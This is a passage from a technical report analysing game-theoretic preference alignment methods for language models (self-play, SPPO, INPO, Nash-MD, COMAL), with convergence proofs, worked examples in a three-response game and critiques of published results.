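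The policy does not settle at some larger distance from the Nash policy either. Within any region where all probabilities stay above a fixed minimum, and outside a small neighbourhood of the Nash policy, each step increases the KL divergence by at least some fixed positive amount. The KL divergence therefore eventually exceeds any limit, so some response that the Nash policy uses gets a probability close to zero. In an exact calculation, the response recovers once the opponent's answers favour it again. In a real training run, it may become so rare that it is never sampled, and so never compared, again.

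The proof requires the Nash policy to give every response positive probability. If one response w instead beats every other by a margin of at least m, the Nash policy always answers w. It then beats the current policy by at least m · (1 − π_t(w)), which reduces the KL divergence by at least η times that amount. The increase from Jensen's inequality is of order η² · (1 − π_t(w)), which is smaller than the reduction if η is well below m, so the last policy does converge to w. A Nash policy may also give positive probability to several responses but not all. The current policy can then move closer to the Nash policy while it still gives weight to the excluded responses, but it can start circling once that weight is gone.

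### Simulated cycles

Liu and colleagues ran iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO on the three-response game. All three cycled and moved away from the Nash policy. For iterative IPO, this follows from the proof, because its exact solution is the multiplicative weights step. SPPO's constant makes almost no difference at small step sizes.

Iterative DPO fits a Bradley-Terry reward in every round, but the Nash policy π_N is still a fixed point. If the current policy is π_N and supplies the responses to compare, every response wins half its comparisons, so the fitted rewards are all equal and the policy doesn't change. Near π_N, every response wins about half its comparisons, and iterative DPO behaves like multiplicative weights with about four times the step size. With η = 0.3, it would complete a circuit in about 25 rounds, and the KL divergence would grow by about 6% per round. So in this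 game, collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy removes the dependence on an outdated reward but doesn't stop the cycling.

### SPO: one player is enough

The standard way to solve a zero-sum game is to train two players against each other. For large networks, this requires keeping two models in memory, and adversarial training is known to be unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one player is enough. If two copies of the same learning algorithm start from the same policy, they receive the same rewards because the game is symmetric. They therefore make the same updates and stay identical, which makes one of them redundant.

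Swamy and colleagues' method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), works with any no-regret algorithm. Regret is the total payoff of the best fixed policy in hindsight minus the total payoff the algorithm collected. An algorithm has no regret if its regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The average policy then approaches a Nash policy at the same rate. Multiplicative weights is one such algorithm, with the bound derived above. When one policy beats all others by a clear margin Δ, and no two of the others differ by more than Δ, Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate, of order 1/T instead of 1/√T.

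SPO was designed for tasks with many steps, such as controlling a simulated robot. The practical version keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent attempts and rewards each new attempt by the share of them it beats. It divides that reward equally over the steps and passes it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The queue works only if every attempt starts from the same task. A language model receives different prompts, so it has to generate at least two responses to each prompt.

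In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues combined three groups of raters whose pooled preferences over three options were circular. SPO found the Nash policy almost exactly for various group sizes, whereas a policy trained on a continually updated reward model usually ended up choosing a single option. Another experiment used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. An attempt lost to any that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the attempt that ended farther from the centre won. The Nash policy spreads its end points over all directions. During training, the robot swept around the full circle repeatedly, so it matched the Nash policy only on average over time, as the theory predicts.

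With some preference labels flipped at random, SPO performed about as well as reward modelling in some environments and noticeably worse in others. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the learned reward model averaging the noise in the labels.

### SPPO: the same update for language models

Wu and colleagues developed SPPO independently, and it differs from SPO mainly in carrying out each step by regression. They prove that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if η is also proportional to 1/√T. The duality gap is twice the exploitability gap, so this agrees with the bound above. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the exact step and that each regression finds it. It also applies to the loss with the true log Z, while the experiments replace log Z with the constant η/2.

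The step size is a larger discrepancy. Wu and colleagues train with η = 1000, but the term η/8 alone exceeds one half, the largest possible gap, once η is above 4. They also evaluate the policies from individual rounds, not the average. The theorem therefore explains where the loss comes from but gives no guarantee for the models they trained.

### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset and colleagues fit the same step with a classification loss. For two responses y and y′ to a prompt, the target is σ(g_t(x,y) − g_t(x,y′)), and the policy's prediction is

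σ((1/η) · [log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x))]).

Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two. They match for all pairs exactly when π is the proximal step. As in REBEL, log Z cancels. The loss resembles DPO's, except that the label is a probability computed from win rates. The pairs can come from any source that covers the relevant responses, including a stronger model.

Two results concern a single round. The exact step satisfies

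P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + (1/η) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t),

because staying at π_t would give the penalised objective a value of one half, and the maximiser can do no worse. In the first step of the three-response game, this guarantees a win rate of 50.14%, and the actual value is 50.28%. The other result bounds the distance between the learned policy and the exact step. The squared distance shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N training pairs, multiplied by a coefficient that grows when the pairs cover the new policy's responses poorly. This is an argument for sampling from the current policy.

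Rosset and colleagues present the steady improvement as a way around the problem that only the average converges. However, it only means that each policy beats the one before it, which can also happen when the policies cycle or spiral outward without any overall progress. Near the Nash policy in the three-response game, with η = 0.3, the current policy beats those from roughly the last 50 steps but loses to those from 50 to 100 steps ago.

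The practical version departs further from the theory. It samples several responses per prompt from the current policy, adds one from a stronger teacher model, and has GPT-4 rate them all. It keeps only pairs with a large difference in rating, trains on them with the ordinary DPO loss, and uses the result as the new reference. Win rates differ by at most one, so the target σ(g_t(x,y) − g_t(x,y′)) never exceeds 0.73, whereas DPO's loss uses a target of one. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply both the win rates and the penalty 1/η by a large constant, which leaves the exact step unchanged but pushes the targets for large-margin pairs towards one. The filter removes the small-margin pairs, for which the approximation would be worst.

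The resulting procedure is close to DPO applied repeatedly, as both Rosset and colleagues and Wu and colleagues observe. The rating step also gives up part of the original aim. If a judge gives each response a single number, the responses to a prompt always form a ranking, so the ratings cannot represent cyclic preferences. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and concluded that the practical procedure does not inherit the guarantees. They also point out that the monotonic improvement is over the previous policy under the given preferences, and does not imply that benchmark scores rise every round.

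### Reductions for decisions with many steps

The methods above turn a preference problem into reward problems by treating a whole response as one choice. Wang and colleagues ask how far this idea extends to general reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through a sequence of states and raters compare whole trajectories (records of states and actions). Earlier work covered bandits, problems with a single choice per round. Nir Ailon and colleagues reduced preference feedback to reward feedback for bandits in 2014, and Dudík and colleagues studied the von Neumann winner for bandits with context in 2015.

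If the preferences do come from a scalar reward, Wang and colleagues place an interface between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, and these functions nearly agree on it relative to one fixed reference trajectory, the interface returns that value without querying the raters. Otherwise it has raters compare the trajectory with the reference many times, converts the share of wins into a reward, and removes the functions that no longer fit.

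The algorithm must be robust, which means that it still finds a near-optimal policy when every reward is off by up to some tolerance κ. It then needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with true rewards, and the number of comparisons is of order

d² / (α² κ²),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how many informative examples it takes to pin down a reward function. For linear rewards it is roughly the number of features. One factor of d comes from the number of trajectories that need comparisons, and the other from the number of comparisons for each. The bound does not grow with the number of trajectories that the algorithm tries, which matters when people do the comparing.

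The quantity α is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. For the Bradley-Terry model, 1/α² is about 26 if rewards differ by at most 1, and nearly 500 million if they can differ by up to 10. When one trajectory almost always wins, measuring how much better it is takes a huge number of comparisons.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the problem can be unsolvable if this function is unknown, or if the better trajectory always wins the comparison. When the better trajectory always wins, the raters' choices give only a ranking. Knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not determine whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. This difficulty arises only when actions have random outcomes. A language model's chosen token is added to the text with certainty, so a ranking is enough to identify the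 best response.

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to a two-player Markov game. Each player controls its own independent copy of the environment and sees only that copy. The players are linked only by the payoff, which is the probability that raters prefer the first player's trajectory. Either player's equilibrium policy is a von Neumann winner of the original problem, so algorithms for Markov games apply.

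A simpler solution exists if the preference depends only on the final states. Each player can then run its own algorithm for an adversarial Markov decision process, in which the environment stays the same but the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. After each episode, raters compare the two final states. The player whose state wins receives a reward of 1, the other receives 0, and earlier steps give no reward. Neither algorithm has to be designed for games. If each player's regret after K episodes is at most β√K, then 16β²/ε² episodes are enough for a duality gap of at most ε.

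Every language model meets the condition on final states. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, so the final state contains the whole response, and any preference between responses is a preference between final states. A single learner playing against itself would also work, by the symmetry argument of Swamy and colleagues.

The main obstacle is the number of states. Algorithms that treat each state separately need few enough states to visit each one, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows ten billion two-token responses. The guarantee also comes from bounding regret, so it applies to the learners' average play over all episodes, not to their final policies.

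## The regularised game: an inner loop that converges, to a slightly different answer

Self-play spirals away from the Nash policy in the three-response game because the win rates push the policy around the equilibrium but never towards it. The KL penalty of RLHF does pull inward, and Munos and colleagues build it into the preference game. Each player pays τ for every unit of KL divergence from π_ref, and the opponent collects the payment, so the game stays zero-sum. A player with policy π now receives, against π′,

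P(π ≻ π′) − ½ − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

An inner loop of proximal steps solves this regularised game. Its last policy converges to an equilibrium that is not a Nash policy of the original game.

### One equilibrium

Against a fixed opponent, a player in the regularised game faces the RLHF problem, with the win rate as reward and τ as the price β. The best reply therefore has the familiar exponential form. Omitting the prompt x, an equilibrium policy π* must be the best reply to itself:

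π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(g*(y)/τ) / Z,

where g*(y) is the win rate of response y against π*. Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one policy satisfies this. To see why, give each response under a policy π the adjusted reward

F_π(y) = g_π(y) − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

its win rate against π minus its share of the penalty. Taking logarithms of the equilibrium formula shows that F_π* has the same value for every response. Now suppose that π and π′ are both equilibria. Then F_π and F_π′ are both constant, so the sum of (π − π′)(F_π − F_π′) over all responses is zero. Computing the same sum directly, the win rates contribute

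P(π ≻ π) − P(π′ ≻ π) − P(π ≻ π′) + P(π′ ≻ π′) = ½ − 1 + ½ = 0,

and the penalties contribute −τ · [KL(π ‖ π′) + KL(π′ ‖ π)]. This can only be zero if the two policies are the same. The win rates drop out completely, and only the penalty distinguishes the two candidates.

### Why every step moves closer

Each step of the inner loop is a proximal step with the adjusted reward of the current policy in place of the plain win rate:

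π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η F_t(y)) = π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η g_t(y)).

The new policy starts from a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the reference policy, and the win rates then tilt it as before. Liu and colleagues prove that if η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), every step satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ/2) · KL(π* ‖ π_t).

The proof begins with an identity for proximal steps. With sums over all responses,

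KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) = η · Σ (π* − π_{t+1}) F_t.

The step makes more progress when the right-hand side is larger. Since F_π* is constant, subtracting it from F_t doesn't change the sum, which then splits into three terms.

- The penalty contributes ητ · [KL(π* ‖ π_t) + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π*) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)]. This is the inward pull.
- The win rates against π_{t+1} and π* contribute zero, by the same cancellation as in the uniqueness argument.
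- The third term is an error. The step uses win rates against π_t, but the opponent has meanwhile become π_{t+1}. The error is at most η · √(KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) · KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1})), and therefore at most (η/2τ) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + (ητ/2) · KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}).

Together they give

(1 − ητ/2) · KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) − (1 − ητ − η/(2τ)) · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

The bound on η makes the last bracket non-negative, so we can drop that term. Dividing by 1 − ητ/2 gives the theorem, because (1 − ητ/2)² is at least 1 − ητ.

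The error bound uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions to at most √(2·KL). It also uses the fact that changing the opponent changes any win rate by at most half that sum. Liu and colleagues omit the 2 from the first and the half from the second, but the two omissions offset each other, so their constants are right.

Liu and colleagues use τ = 0.1 and η = 0.3 in their experiment on the three-response game. The theorem only covers η up to 0.196, but the policy converges anyway. In a linear approximation near the equilibrium, the KL divergence falls by about 5.5% per step. The policy circles the equilibrium about once every 100 steps, as it does without the penalty, but the divergence now shrinks by a factor of about 300 per circuit instead of growing by 50%.

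### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this game called Nash-MD. The MD stands for mirror descent, the family of methods to which proximal steps belong. It first forms the geometric mixture

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ),

and then takes a proximal step in which π_mix is both the opponent and the policy in the penalty. The solution is π_{t+1} ∝ π_mix · exp(η g_mix), where g_mix is the win rate against the mixture. The update in the theorem above differs only in its opponent, which is π_t.

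Munos and colleagues prove that KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η². With a step size that shrinks as 2/(τ(t+2)), the last policy after T rounds satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

The constant doesn't depend on the smallest probability in π_ref, which is an advantage when individual answers are extremely unlikely. But the bound is slow. In the three-response game with τ = 0.1, the divergence starts at about 0.101, and the bound guarantees a fall to 0.001 only after 800,000 rounds. The theorem of Liu and colleagues guarantees the same reduction in 468 steps with a fixed step size. Nash-MD cannot reach π* exactly with a fixed step size, because the policy it settles on is balanced against the mixture, not against itself.

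Sampling from the mixture is also awkward for a language model. The mixture is defined over whole responses, and its normalising constant is a sum over all of them, so Munos and colleagues sample from an approximation. Their practical version updates the policy by ordinary policy gradients, weighting each sampled response by

P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

with y from the current policy and y′ from the mixture. It also treats the mixing weight as a free setting between 0 (pure self-play) and 1 (always playing the reference policy); on a summarisation task, values between the extremes did best.

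### INPO

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid both the mixture and the estimation of win rates. Their method, INPO, starts from the IPO loss, [h(winner) − h(loser) − η/2]², whose minimiser satisfies h(y) = η g_t(y) plus a constant. Nothing in the derivation of that result depends on what h contains besides log π, so replacing π_t in IPO's h(y) = log(π(y)/π_t(y)) only changes the policy from which the step departs. The regularised step departs from the geometric average of the two anchors, so the right choice is

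h(y) = log π(y) − ητ · log π_ref(y) − (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y).

With this h, minimising the same squared loss gives the regularised step. The average's normalising constant cancels in h(winner) − h(loser), so we don't need to compute it or sample from the average. The pairs must still come from π_t, because the policy they are sampled from is the opponent in the win rate.

Zhang and colleagues write η for what this report calls 1/η. In this report's notation, their language-model runs use η = 200 and τ = 1/600, so ητ is one third and the reference policy gets a third of the weight in each step. For that τ, the theorem allows η only up to about 0.0033, which is 60,000 times smaller. As with SPPO, the theory explains the loss but doesn't apply to these runs. Zhang and colleagues also prove their own last-iterate bound, which has the same 1/(τ²T) form as the one for Nash-MD and assumes exact steps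 and a bounded log(π/π_ref).

Zhang and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, train only on the best and worst response to each prompt. They pick these from eight responses with a knockout tournament, which takes eleven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same game and the same pair of anchors to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It replaces the squared loss with a logistic one. The method becomes DPO when all the weight is on the reference policy, and pure self-play when none is. However, the logistic loss, like DPO's, doesn't give the exact win-rate step even with unlimited data.

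### Self-play with other penalties

*RSPO* (regularised self-play policy optimisation) adds a penalty, λ · R(π, π_ref), to the SPPO loss, where R can be any convex measure of distance from the reference policy. Nash-MD and INPO both rely on the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref), because only that penalty turns into a geometric average. RSPO can instead use, for example, the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which penalises a policy for dropping responses that the reference policy gives.

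The convergence proof for *RSPO* builds on magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm that pulls each update toward the reference policy. Each step maximises η times the average win rate, minus KL(π ‖ π_t), minus a multiple of R(π, π_ref). The last policy converges to the regularised equilibrium if R is curved enough relative to the KL divergence and η is small enough. *RSPO* gives R the weight τ in this step, but setting the step's gradient to zero shows that the policy then converges to the equilibrium for regularisation strength τ/η. To reach the equilibrium for strength τ, the weight has to be ητ.

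SPPO's squared loss matches this update only if the responses come from the policy being trained. The *RSPO* experiments approximate this by making a single optimiser update on each batch.

### What the penalty costs

The regularised equilibrium no longer wins half the time against every rival. Against an opponent π, its payoff in the regularised game is at least zero, since that is what an equilibrium guarantees in a symmetric zero-sum game. Rearranging the payoff gives

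P(π* ≻ π) ≥ ½ + τ · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ ½ − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The shortfall can be large only against opponents far from the reference policy. Against the best-of-1,000 opponent, whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 6.9, the equilibrium wins at least 43% of the time with τ = 0.01. With τ = 0.1, the lower bound on the win rate is negative, so it gives no guarantee.

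In the three-response game with τ = 0.1 and π_ref = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the regularised equilibrium is about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), while the Nash policy is (0.364, 0.273, 0.364). Response c beats the regularised equilibrium 52.9% of the time and a beats it 52.2% of the time. The equilibrium formula gives the exact win rate of each response:

g*(y) = ½ + τ · [log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)].

The responses that beat π* are therefore those whose probability has risen most from the reference policy. Their win rates would justify more probability, but the penalty prevents this. Here the probability of c has risen by 48% and that of a by 37%, while that of b has fallen by 44%.

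### Choosing τ

A smaller τ brings the equilibrium closer to the Nash policy but makes the inner loop converge more slowly. The next table shows both effects in the three-response game. The last column gives the number of steps after which the theorem guarantees that the KL divergence has fallen to a hundredth, using the largest step size the theorem allows.

| τ | Regularised equilibrium (a, b, c) | Win rate of the best opponent | Largest η | Steps |
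|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185, 0.471, 0.344 | 63.3% (c) | 0.67 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.275, 0.280, 0.445 | 52.9% (c) | 0.20 | 468 |
| 0.01 | 0.356, 0.270, 0.374 | 50.5% (a) | 0.02 | about 46,000 |

With τ = 1, the best opponent does almost as well against the resulting policy as against the starting policy, which loses to c 64% of the time. For small τ, the largest step size is about 2τ, and each step removes a fraction τ² of the divergence. An exploitability gap of ε requires τ of order ε, so the number of steps grows as 1/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor.

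Plain self-play's average policy needs the same order of steps as the regularised game, with better constants. To hold a best-of-1,000 opponent to an advantage of at most 0.1, the average policy needs 345 rounds. Under the bias bound, the regularised game needs τ = 0.0145, and the theorem's bound is then about 4,800 steps for each reduction of the divergence by a factor of e. The penalty gives developers a single final policy they can deploy, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps, at least in these worst-case bounds.

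These counts assume exact win rates. With sampled comparisons, a small τ has a worse problem, as Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They construct a game in which INPO's gap stays above a constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ)),

where n is the number of samples per round and T the number of rounds. For τ = 0.1 the exponential is only 12, so the result is harmless. For τ = 0.01 it is 72 billion, and INPO fails at least half the time until n(T + 1) passes nine billion.

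The equilibrium formula suggests why. It divides a lead in win rate by τ before exponentiating, so with a small τ a response can dominate the equilibrium even if the reference policy almost never gives it. INPO samples only from its current policy and may not come across that response for a very long time. The game is a worst case, and nobody has shown that real prompts resemble it. But the result means that making τ tiny is not a safe way to remove the bias.

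Nan and colleagues propose an algorithm that trains a separate explorer policy to search deliberately for opponents in poorly known parts of the game, then compares the explorer's responses with those of earlier policies. It also rewards the new policy for keeping its own recent responses likely, which stabilises the update. They prove that the algorithm removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ.

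### Wanting the penalty for its own sake

The penalty makes the inner loop converge but biases its solution. Munos and colleagues give two reasons to want this bias. The preference model is inaccurate on unfamiliar responses, and developers may need to stay near a policy they know to be safe.

The regularised equilibrium does offer some protection. Taking π_ref as the opponent in the bound above gives

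P(π* ≻ π_ref) ≥ ½ + τ · KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

The equilibrium policy's win rate against the reference policy is at least 1/2 plus τ times its divergence from the reference. Since a win rate cannot exceed one, the divergence is at most 1/(2τ). The equilibrium formula also implies that the odds between any two responses differ from the reference policy's by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), or about 22,000 for τ = 0.1. A harmful answer that the reference policy gives once in a billion times therefore stays rare, even if the preference model wrongly favours it.

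At the settings used for language models, this protection mostly disappears. With τ = 1/600, the divergence may be as large as 300 and the odds may change by a factor of e^600. If such a model stays near its reference policy, this is more likely due to the short training and the one-third weight in each step than to the equilibrium.

Some penalty still helped in experiments. In the *RSPO* experiments on Mistral-7B, unpenalised SPPO was rerun for up to nine rounds, longer than Wu and colleagues had trained it, but the best model was still the third, with a length-corrected win rate of 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. With a mixture of forward and reverse KL penalties, the win rate was lower than SPPO's after the first round (23.2% against 24.8%) but reached 35.4% after the third. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), reached 34.2% alone. It also made the model's answers more varied, as measured by the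 overlap in wording between 16 answers to the same prompt.

The gains were smaller on other base models, about five points on an eight-billion-parameter Llama and just over one on a two-billion-parameter Gemma. The comparison also favours *RSPO* somewhat, because SPPO ran with its default settings while *RSPO* used the type and strength of penalty that worked best for each base model. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the penalty from INPO lowered its score on the same benchmark by only one to two points.

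If the reference policy π_ref is weak, the penalty holds the policy back by keeping it near π_ref. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3, a penalty strong enough to keep long training stable also lowered INPO's best win rate. To fix this, they let the inner loop settle and then update the reference policy.

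## Moving the reference policy: the outer loop that reaches the Nash policy

The regularised game gives developers a final policy they can deploy, but the penalty keeps that policy away from the Nash policy, and a weaker penalty makes the inner loop slow. Liu and colleagues keep the penalty and move the reference policy instead. Their algorithm, COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm), works as follows:

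1. Take the initial policy as the reference policy π_ref.
2. Run the inner loop until it has solved, or nearly solved, the regularised game around π_ref.
3. Make the solution the new π_ref and go back to step 2.

The bias disappears because the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, and that distance shrinks as the policies converge. If a round returns the policy it started from, the penalty is zero, and by the equilibrium formula every response the policy can produce wins exactly half the time against it. Conversely, a round that starts from a Nash policy returns that policy, because it is already a best reply to itself and moving away from it would only add a penalty.

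Step 2 can use any solver, which is why the name includes "meta". Liu and colleagues give versions that use INPO, SPPO, DRO, REBEL and GRPO.

### A reward that depends on the answer

Let π_t be the reference policy in outer round t and π_{t+1} the solution of the regularised game around it. The equilibrium formula becomes

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(g_{t+1}(y)/τ) / Z,

where g_{t+1}(y) is the win rate of response y against the *new* policy, π_{t+1}. Plain self-play with step size η = 1/τ has the same formula with g_t, the win rate against the old policy. Nothing else differs, but in the three-response game this decides whether the policy converges. With τ = 0.1, one COMAL round cuts the KL divergence from the Nash policy from 0.122 to 0.021. A self-play step of the same strength, η = 10, raises it to 0.603.

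The win rates push the policy around the Nash policy, much like motion around a circle. A step that follows the direction of motion at its starting point leaves the circle along a tangent and ends further from the Nash policy, while a step that follows the direction at its end point ends closer.

The difficulty is that computing g_{t+1} requires knowing π_{t+1}. The general scheme is called the conceptual prox method, which Liu and colleagues take from Arkadi Nemirovski. It is "conceptual" because every step requires solving a game, and Tiapkin and colleagues note that solving it exactly can be as hard as solving the original game. COMAL uses its inner loop to solve these games, since the penalty makes each one solvable by proximal steps. *Clairvoyant Regret Minimization* (2022) relates the same method to learners that respond to the opponent's next policy instead of the last one.

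Researchers used this idea in game-playing systems before it was applied to language models. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) studied games such as poker, in which players do not see everything. Earlier proofs had shown recurrence, meaning that play keeps returning close to where it began, and they extended these proofs to such games. They found that play converged when they added a regularisation term to the reward, and used this to build algorithms that reach the Nash equilibrium exactly. Liu and colleagues also place a later system for the board game Stratego in this line of work.

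### Why every round moves closer

The proof that each round helps takes only a few lines. For any policy π, the formula for π_{t+1} gives

KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π ‖ π_t) − (1/τ) · P(π ≻ π_{t+1}) + log Z.

Putting π = π_{t+1} makes the left-hand side zero, and a policy wins half the time against itself, so log Z = 1/(2τ) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t). Substituting this back,

KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − (1/τ) · [P(π ≻ π_{t+1}) − ½].

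Now let π be a Nash policy π_N. It wins at least half the time against everything, so the last bracket is not negative, and

KL(π_N ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_N ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

In each round, the distance to the Nash policy falls by at least as much as the policy moves. This holds for any penalty τ > 0, so developers can change τ between rounds and do not need to shrink it towards zero. In plain self-play, the corresponding change in distance was log Z_t − η/2, which is never negative.

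The next table follows exact COMAL rounds in the three-response game, with τ = 0.1. The Nash policy is (0.364, 0.273, 0.364).

| Outer round | Policy (a, b, c) | KL from the Nash policy | Exploitability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200, 0.500, 0.300 | 0.1220 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 0.275, 0.280, 0.445 | 0.0211 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.359, 0.239, 0.402 | 0.0042 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.380, 0.258, 0.362 | 0.0008 | 0.007 |

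In the first round, KL(π_1 ‖ π_0) is 0.101, exactly the drop from 0.122 to 0.021. The inequality holds with equality in this game because every policy wins half the time against a Nash policy that uses all the responses. The exploitability gap falls less evenly. In the second round it goes only from 0.029 to 0.025, while the KL divergence shrinks fivefold. The theorem gives no guarantee about the gap in any single round.

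### Convergence of the last policy

Liu and colleagues prove that the policies π_t converge to a Nash policy if some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response that the initial policy can produce. The proof has four steps.

Adding the inequality over all rounds shows that the KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) terms sum to at most KL(π_N ‖ π_1). This bound is finite, so the KL divergence between successive policies shrinks to zero.

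No response dies out. The divergence from π_N never exceeds its initial value D, and this keeps every response that π_N uses above a floor. If π_N gives a response probability p, then π_t gives it at least p · exp(−D/p − 1). In the three-response game, no response ever falls below 6%. (The published bound lacks the −1 and is not valid in general, but the argument needs only some positive floor.)

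Because probabilities are bounded, some subsequence of the policies converges to a limit π_L. Since the movements shrink to zero, π_L satisfies the formula with itself on both sides, π_L ∝ π_L · exp(g_L/τ), where g_L is each response's win rate against π_L. The floor ensures that π_L gives every response positive probability, so by the formula all responses have the same win rate against π_L, which must be one half. No response beats π_L, so π_L is a Nash policy.

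The whole sequence converges to π_L. Since π_L is a Nash policy, the inequality applies to it, so KL(π_L ‖ π_t) never increases with t. This divergence goes to zero along the subsequence, so it goes to zero along the whole sequence.

This is the first result in the series that covers the original game and the final policy together.

### Approximate inner solutions

Nobody solves the regularised game exactly, so Liu and colleagues also prove a version with errors. Let ε_t be the KL divergence from the exact solution of round t to the policy that the inner loop returns. The policies still converge to a Nash policy if

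ε_t ≤ c²/(9t⁴),

where c is a constant that depends on the game and the initial policy. An error of ε in KL divergence shifts probabilities by about √ε, and this can push the policy away from the Nash policy by a similar amount. With errors of order 1/t⁴, the total push is of order 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. With errors of order 1/t², it would be of order 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit.

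The inner loop cuts its error by a constant factor with each step, so the number of steps needed to reach an error of 1/t⁴ grows only like log t. The published proof bounds one error term by a multiple of ε_t, but the correct bound is a multiple of √ε_t. Another term is already of order √ε_t, so correcting this changes the constant but not the order.

The constant is the weak point. Liu and colleagues define it as

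c = p · exp(−(D + 2)/p),

where p is now the smallest probability that the Nash policy gives any response, and D is a bound on the initial divergence, equal to the number of responses times the logarithm of 1 over the smallest initial probability. In the three-response game, D is 4.83 and c is about 4 × 10⁻¹². The first round would have to be accurate to 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴. With the largest step size that the inner-loop theorem allows, that takes about 5,300 inner steps.

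If the least-used response in the Nash policy had a probability of one in a thousand, c would be below e^(−2000). Because the inner loop converges geometrically, the number of steps needed grows only in proportion to 1/p for a given D. But this count assumes exact win rates, and no realistic number of sampled comparisons could give the accuracy needed.

### The published simulation

Liu and colleagues ran COMAL on the three-response game with τ = 0.1, η = 0.3 and 200 outer rounds of 25 inner steps each. The exploitability gap fell to around 10⁻¹¹ over these 5,000 steps. They got the same result when the algorithm used only sampled preferences, with enough samples per step to make the noise negligible.

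A linear approximation near the Nash policy explains this success. An exact round with τ = 0.1 divides the distance to the Nash policy by about 5.4. A round of 25 inner steps reduces it by only 23%, but 200 such rounds are enough to reach a gap of about 10⁻¹². The theorems do not explain the success, because the step size is again above the limit in the inner-loop theorem, and 25 steps leave about a quarter of the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium, far more than the tolerance above.

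The same approximation gives a minimum length for the inner loop. With one inner step per round, the reference policy and the current policy are the same when the step begins, so the penalty has no effect and COMAL reduces to plain self-play. With these settings, the policy spirals outward for ten or fewer inner steps and converges for eleven or more. With 50 steps, each round divides the distance to the Nash policy by about 4.6. Liu and colleagues likewise advise updating the reference policy, but not at every step, since that makes training unstable.

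In their language-model runs, they used three outer rounds of six training iterations each. For Llama-3, they also strengthened the penalties after the first round, when training with weak penalties started to break down.

### How many rounds it takes

There is no proven rate for the outer loop. The theorem says that the last policy converges eventually, not how soon. A rate does exist for the average of the policies from all outer rounds. Summing the equation for a general opponent π over T rounds gives

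P(π ≻ average policy) − ½ ≤ τ · KL(π ‖ π_1)/T.

The bound for plain self-play was KL(π ‖ π_1)/(ηT) + η/8. The bound for COMAL's outer loop has no η/8 term, so there is no longer any reason to take small steps. However, each outer round requires an entire inner loop, and deploying an average policy is still impractical.

For a game with three responses that beat each other in a circle, the speed near the Nash policy is easy to work out. If the three margins are m₁, m₂ and m₃, one exact round divides the KL divergence by

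1 + m₁m₂m₃ / ((m₁ + m₂ + m₃) · τ²).

With margins of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the fraction is 0.0436/τ². The next table uses this fraction to estimate the work needed to reduce the divergence to a hundredth. The inner steps are those the inner-loop theorem requires in each round to cut the inner error to a hundredth.

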